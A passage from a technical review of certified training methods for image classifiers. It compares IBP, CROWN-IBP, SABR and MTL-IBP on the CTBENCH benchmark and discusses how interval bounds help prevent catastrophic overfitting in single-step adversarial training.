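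SABR and MTL-IBP remain well ahead of IBP and CROWN-IBP at the two small radii. SABR's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet is eight points higher than in *CTBENCH*, with boxes only 0.2% as wide as the full training box. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front of best trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy. The networks with the highest natural accuracy come from IBP and CROWN-IBP, while SABR and MTL-IBP offer better trade-offs where certified accuracy is higher. On MNIST at 0.3, a tuned IBP network reaches 94.00% certified accuracy, as high as any method in *CTBENCH*. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

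### How far to trust the tuned scores

The search trained each network only once, so a lucky run could put mediocre settings on the front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen settings for 2/255 with three seeds, some were worse than others on both measures. The largest standard deviation for any method was 0.5 points, and they disregard differences smaller than that when comparing their results with earlier ones. By that standard, the five-point gap between CROWN-IBP and IBP at 2/255 is large enough to count, but three of the six differences between the methods' highest certified accuracies at 8/255 are too small.

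Like much earlier work, the main search used the test images to choose hyperparameters. To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held back for tuning. The fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. The researchers conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstated how well these methods generalise. If the final networks never trained on the held-back images, the smaller training set could explain some of the drop.

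Fast bounds are also an imperfect way to compare networks during the search. For IBP and CROWN-IBP at 8/255, they ranked the networks on the front in the same order as the complete verifier. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.33 over ten networks. The search may therefore have missed MTL-IBP networks that are robust but hard to certify quickly, in which case MTL-IBP's true lead at this radius would be larger than measured.

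### Provable robustness and robustness under attack

Certified training has somewhat lower accuracy under attack than adversarial training at small radii. *CTBENCH* includes two adversarial baselines, PGD training and EDAC. The table compares their accuracy under attack with that of IBP and the best certified method in each setting.

| Setting | PGD | EDAC | IBP | Best certified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
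| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.95% | 98.27% | 98.58% (TAPS) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 95.02% | 94.30% | 94.66% (TAPS) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 72.42% | 56.10% | 67.69% (MTL-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.93% | 42.48% | 35.48% | 36.11% (SABR) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 33.16% | 19.84% | 28.49% (MTL-IBP) |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, PGD training leads MTL-IBP by 4.7 points under attack and by almost ten in natural accuracy. The two networks differ much more in certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's is 64.41%, so its true robust accuracy lies between that and its 67.69% accuracy under attack. For the PGD network, the upper limit is 72.41%, but the lower limit is probably close to zero. The verifier failed on all ten images it tried. That result alone is quite compatible with a certified accuracy of 20%, but the verifier also failed almost completely on the adversarially trained teacher in the previous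 section, which suggests a much lower figure.

At the large radii, some certified methods match or beat PGD training, though not EDAC. The result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 depends on a weak baseline. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of seven-layer network with ten-step PGD and measured 40.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, which is higher than any certified network in *CTBENCH*.

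### Certified training as a defence against attacks

Certified training is normally tuned for provable robustness, so its accuracy under attack may be lower than it could be. De Palma and colleagues tuned it for accuracy under attack instead. They were mainly interested in single-step adversarial training, which reduces computation by replacing the many steps of PGD with one. The simplest single-step attack, FGSM, moves every input coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Networks trained this way can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which they still resist the single-step attack but their accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost zero.

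De Palma and colleagues noticed that adversarial training with more attack steps leaves networks with a lower IBP loss, and asked whether lowering that loss directly would prevent the collapse. They added interval bounds to single-step training through MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, and through a cheaper penalty of their own called ForwAbs. ForwAbs propagates only the widths of the intervals:

$$\bar\delta^1=2\epsilon\,|W^1|\,\mathbf 1,\qquad \bar\delta^k=|W^k|\,\bar\delta^{k-1}$$

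The penalty is the sum of the final widths, multiplied by an adjustable weight. ForwAbs is even looser than IBP because it leaves out the ReLUs, which can only narrow an interval. It takes one pass through the network, while IBP takes about two.

All three methods kept FGSM training from collapsing on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and 24/255. They also prevented collapse at 20/255 and 24/255 with N-FGSM, a stronger single-step method that adds noise before the attack. MTL-IBP was less reliable on SVHN, where it caused a collapse at 12/255 that N-FGSM alone avoided.

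Certified training worked better with shallower networks and longer training. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a seven-layer network after 160 passes over the data, averaged over five runs. PGD-5 and PGD-10 are adversarial training with five and ten attack steps.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
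| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |

IBP uses no attacks in training, yet at 24/255 on CIFAR-10 it gives higher accuracy under attack than PGD-10, by more than the uncertainty in either average. At 16/255 its lead is within that uncertainty. Both methods' accuracy under attack is low, given that a network that always gives the same answer would get 10%. IBP also has much lower natural accuracy, with 23.5% at 24/255 against 40.0% for PGD-10.

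At 8/255 the order reverses, and IBP trails PGD-10 by almost 11 points. In *CTBENCH* the gap between IBP and PGD training at this radius is only half a point, because IBP scores six points higher and PGD four points lower. The IBP runs in *CTBENCH* lasted 240 passes over the data instead of 160, which may explain part of IBP's higher score. Comparisons between certified and adversarial training therefore need the same care over schedules and tuning as comparisons between relaxations.

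The tuned settings of Exp-IBP suggest that, at large radii, interval bounds improve accuracy under attack as well as making a network easier to verify. De Palma and colleagues chose the weight of the IBP loss solely for accuracy under attack, and the best values on CIFAR-10 were 0.005 at 8/255 and 0.75 at 24/255. The weight also rises with the radius when researchers tune for certified accuracy. The benefit did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where the best weight at 24/255 was again 0.75 but Exp-IBP's accuracy under attack was only about half that of PGD-10.
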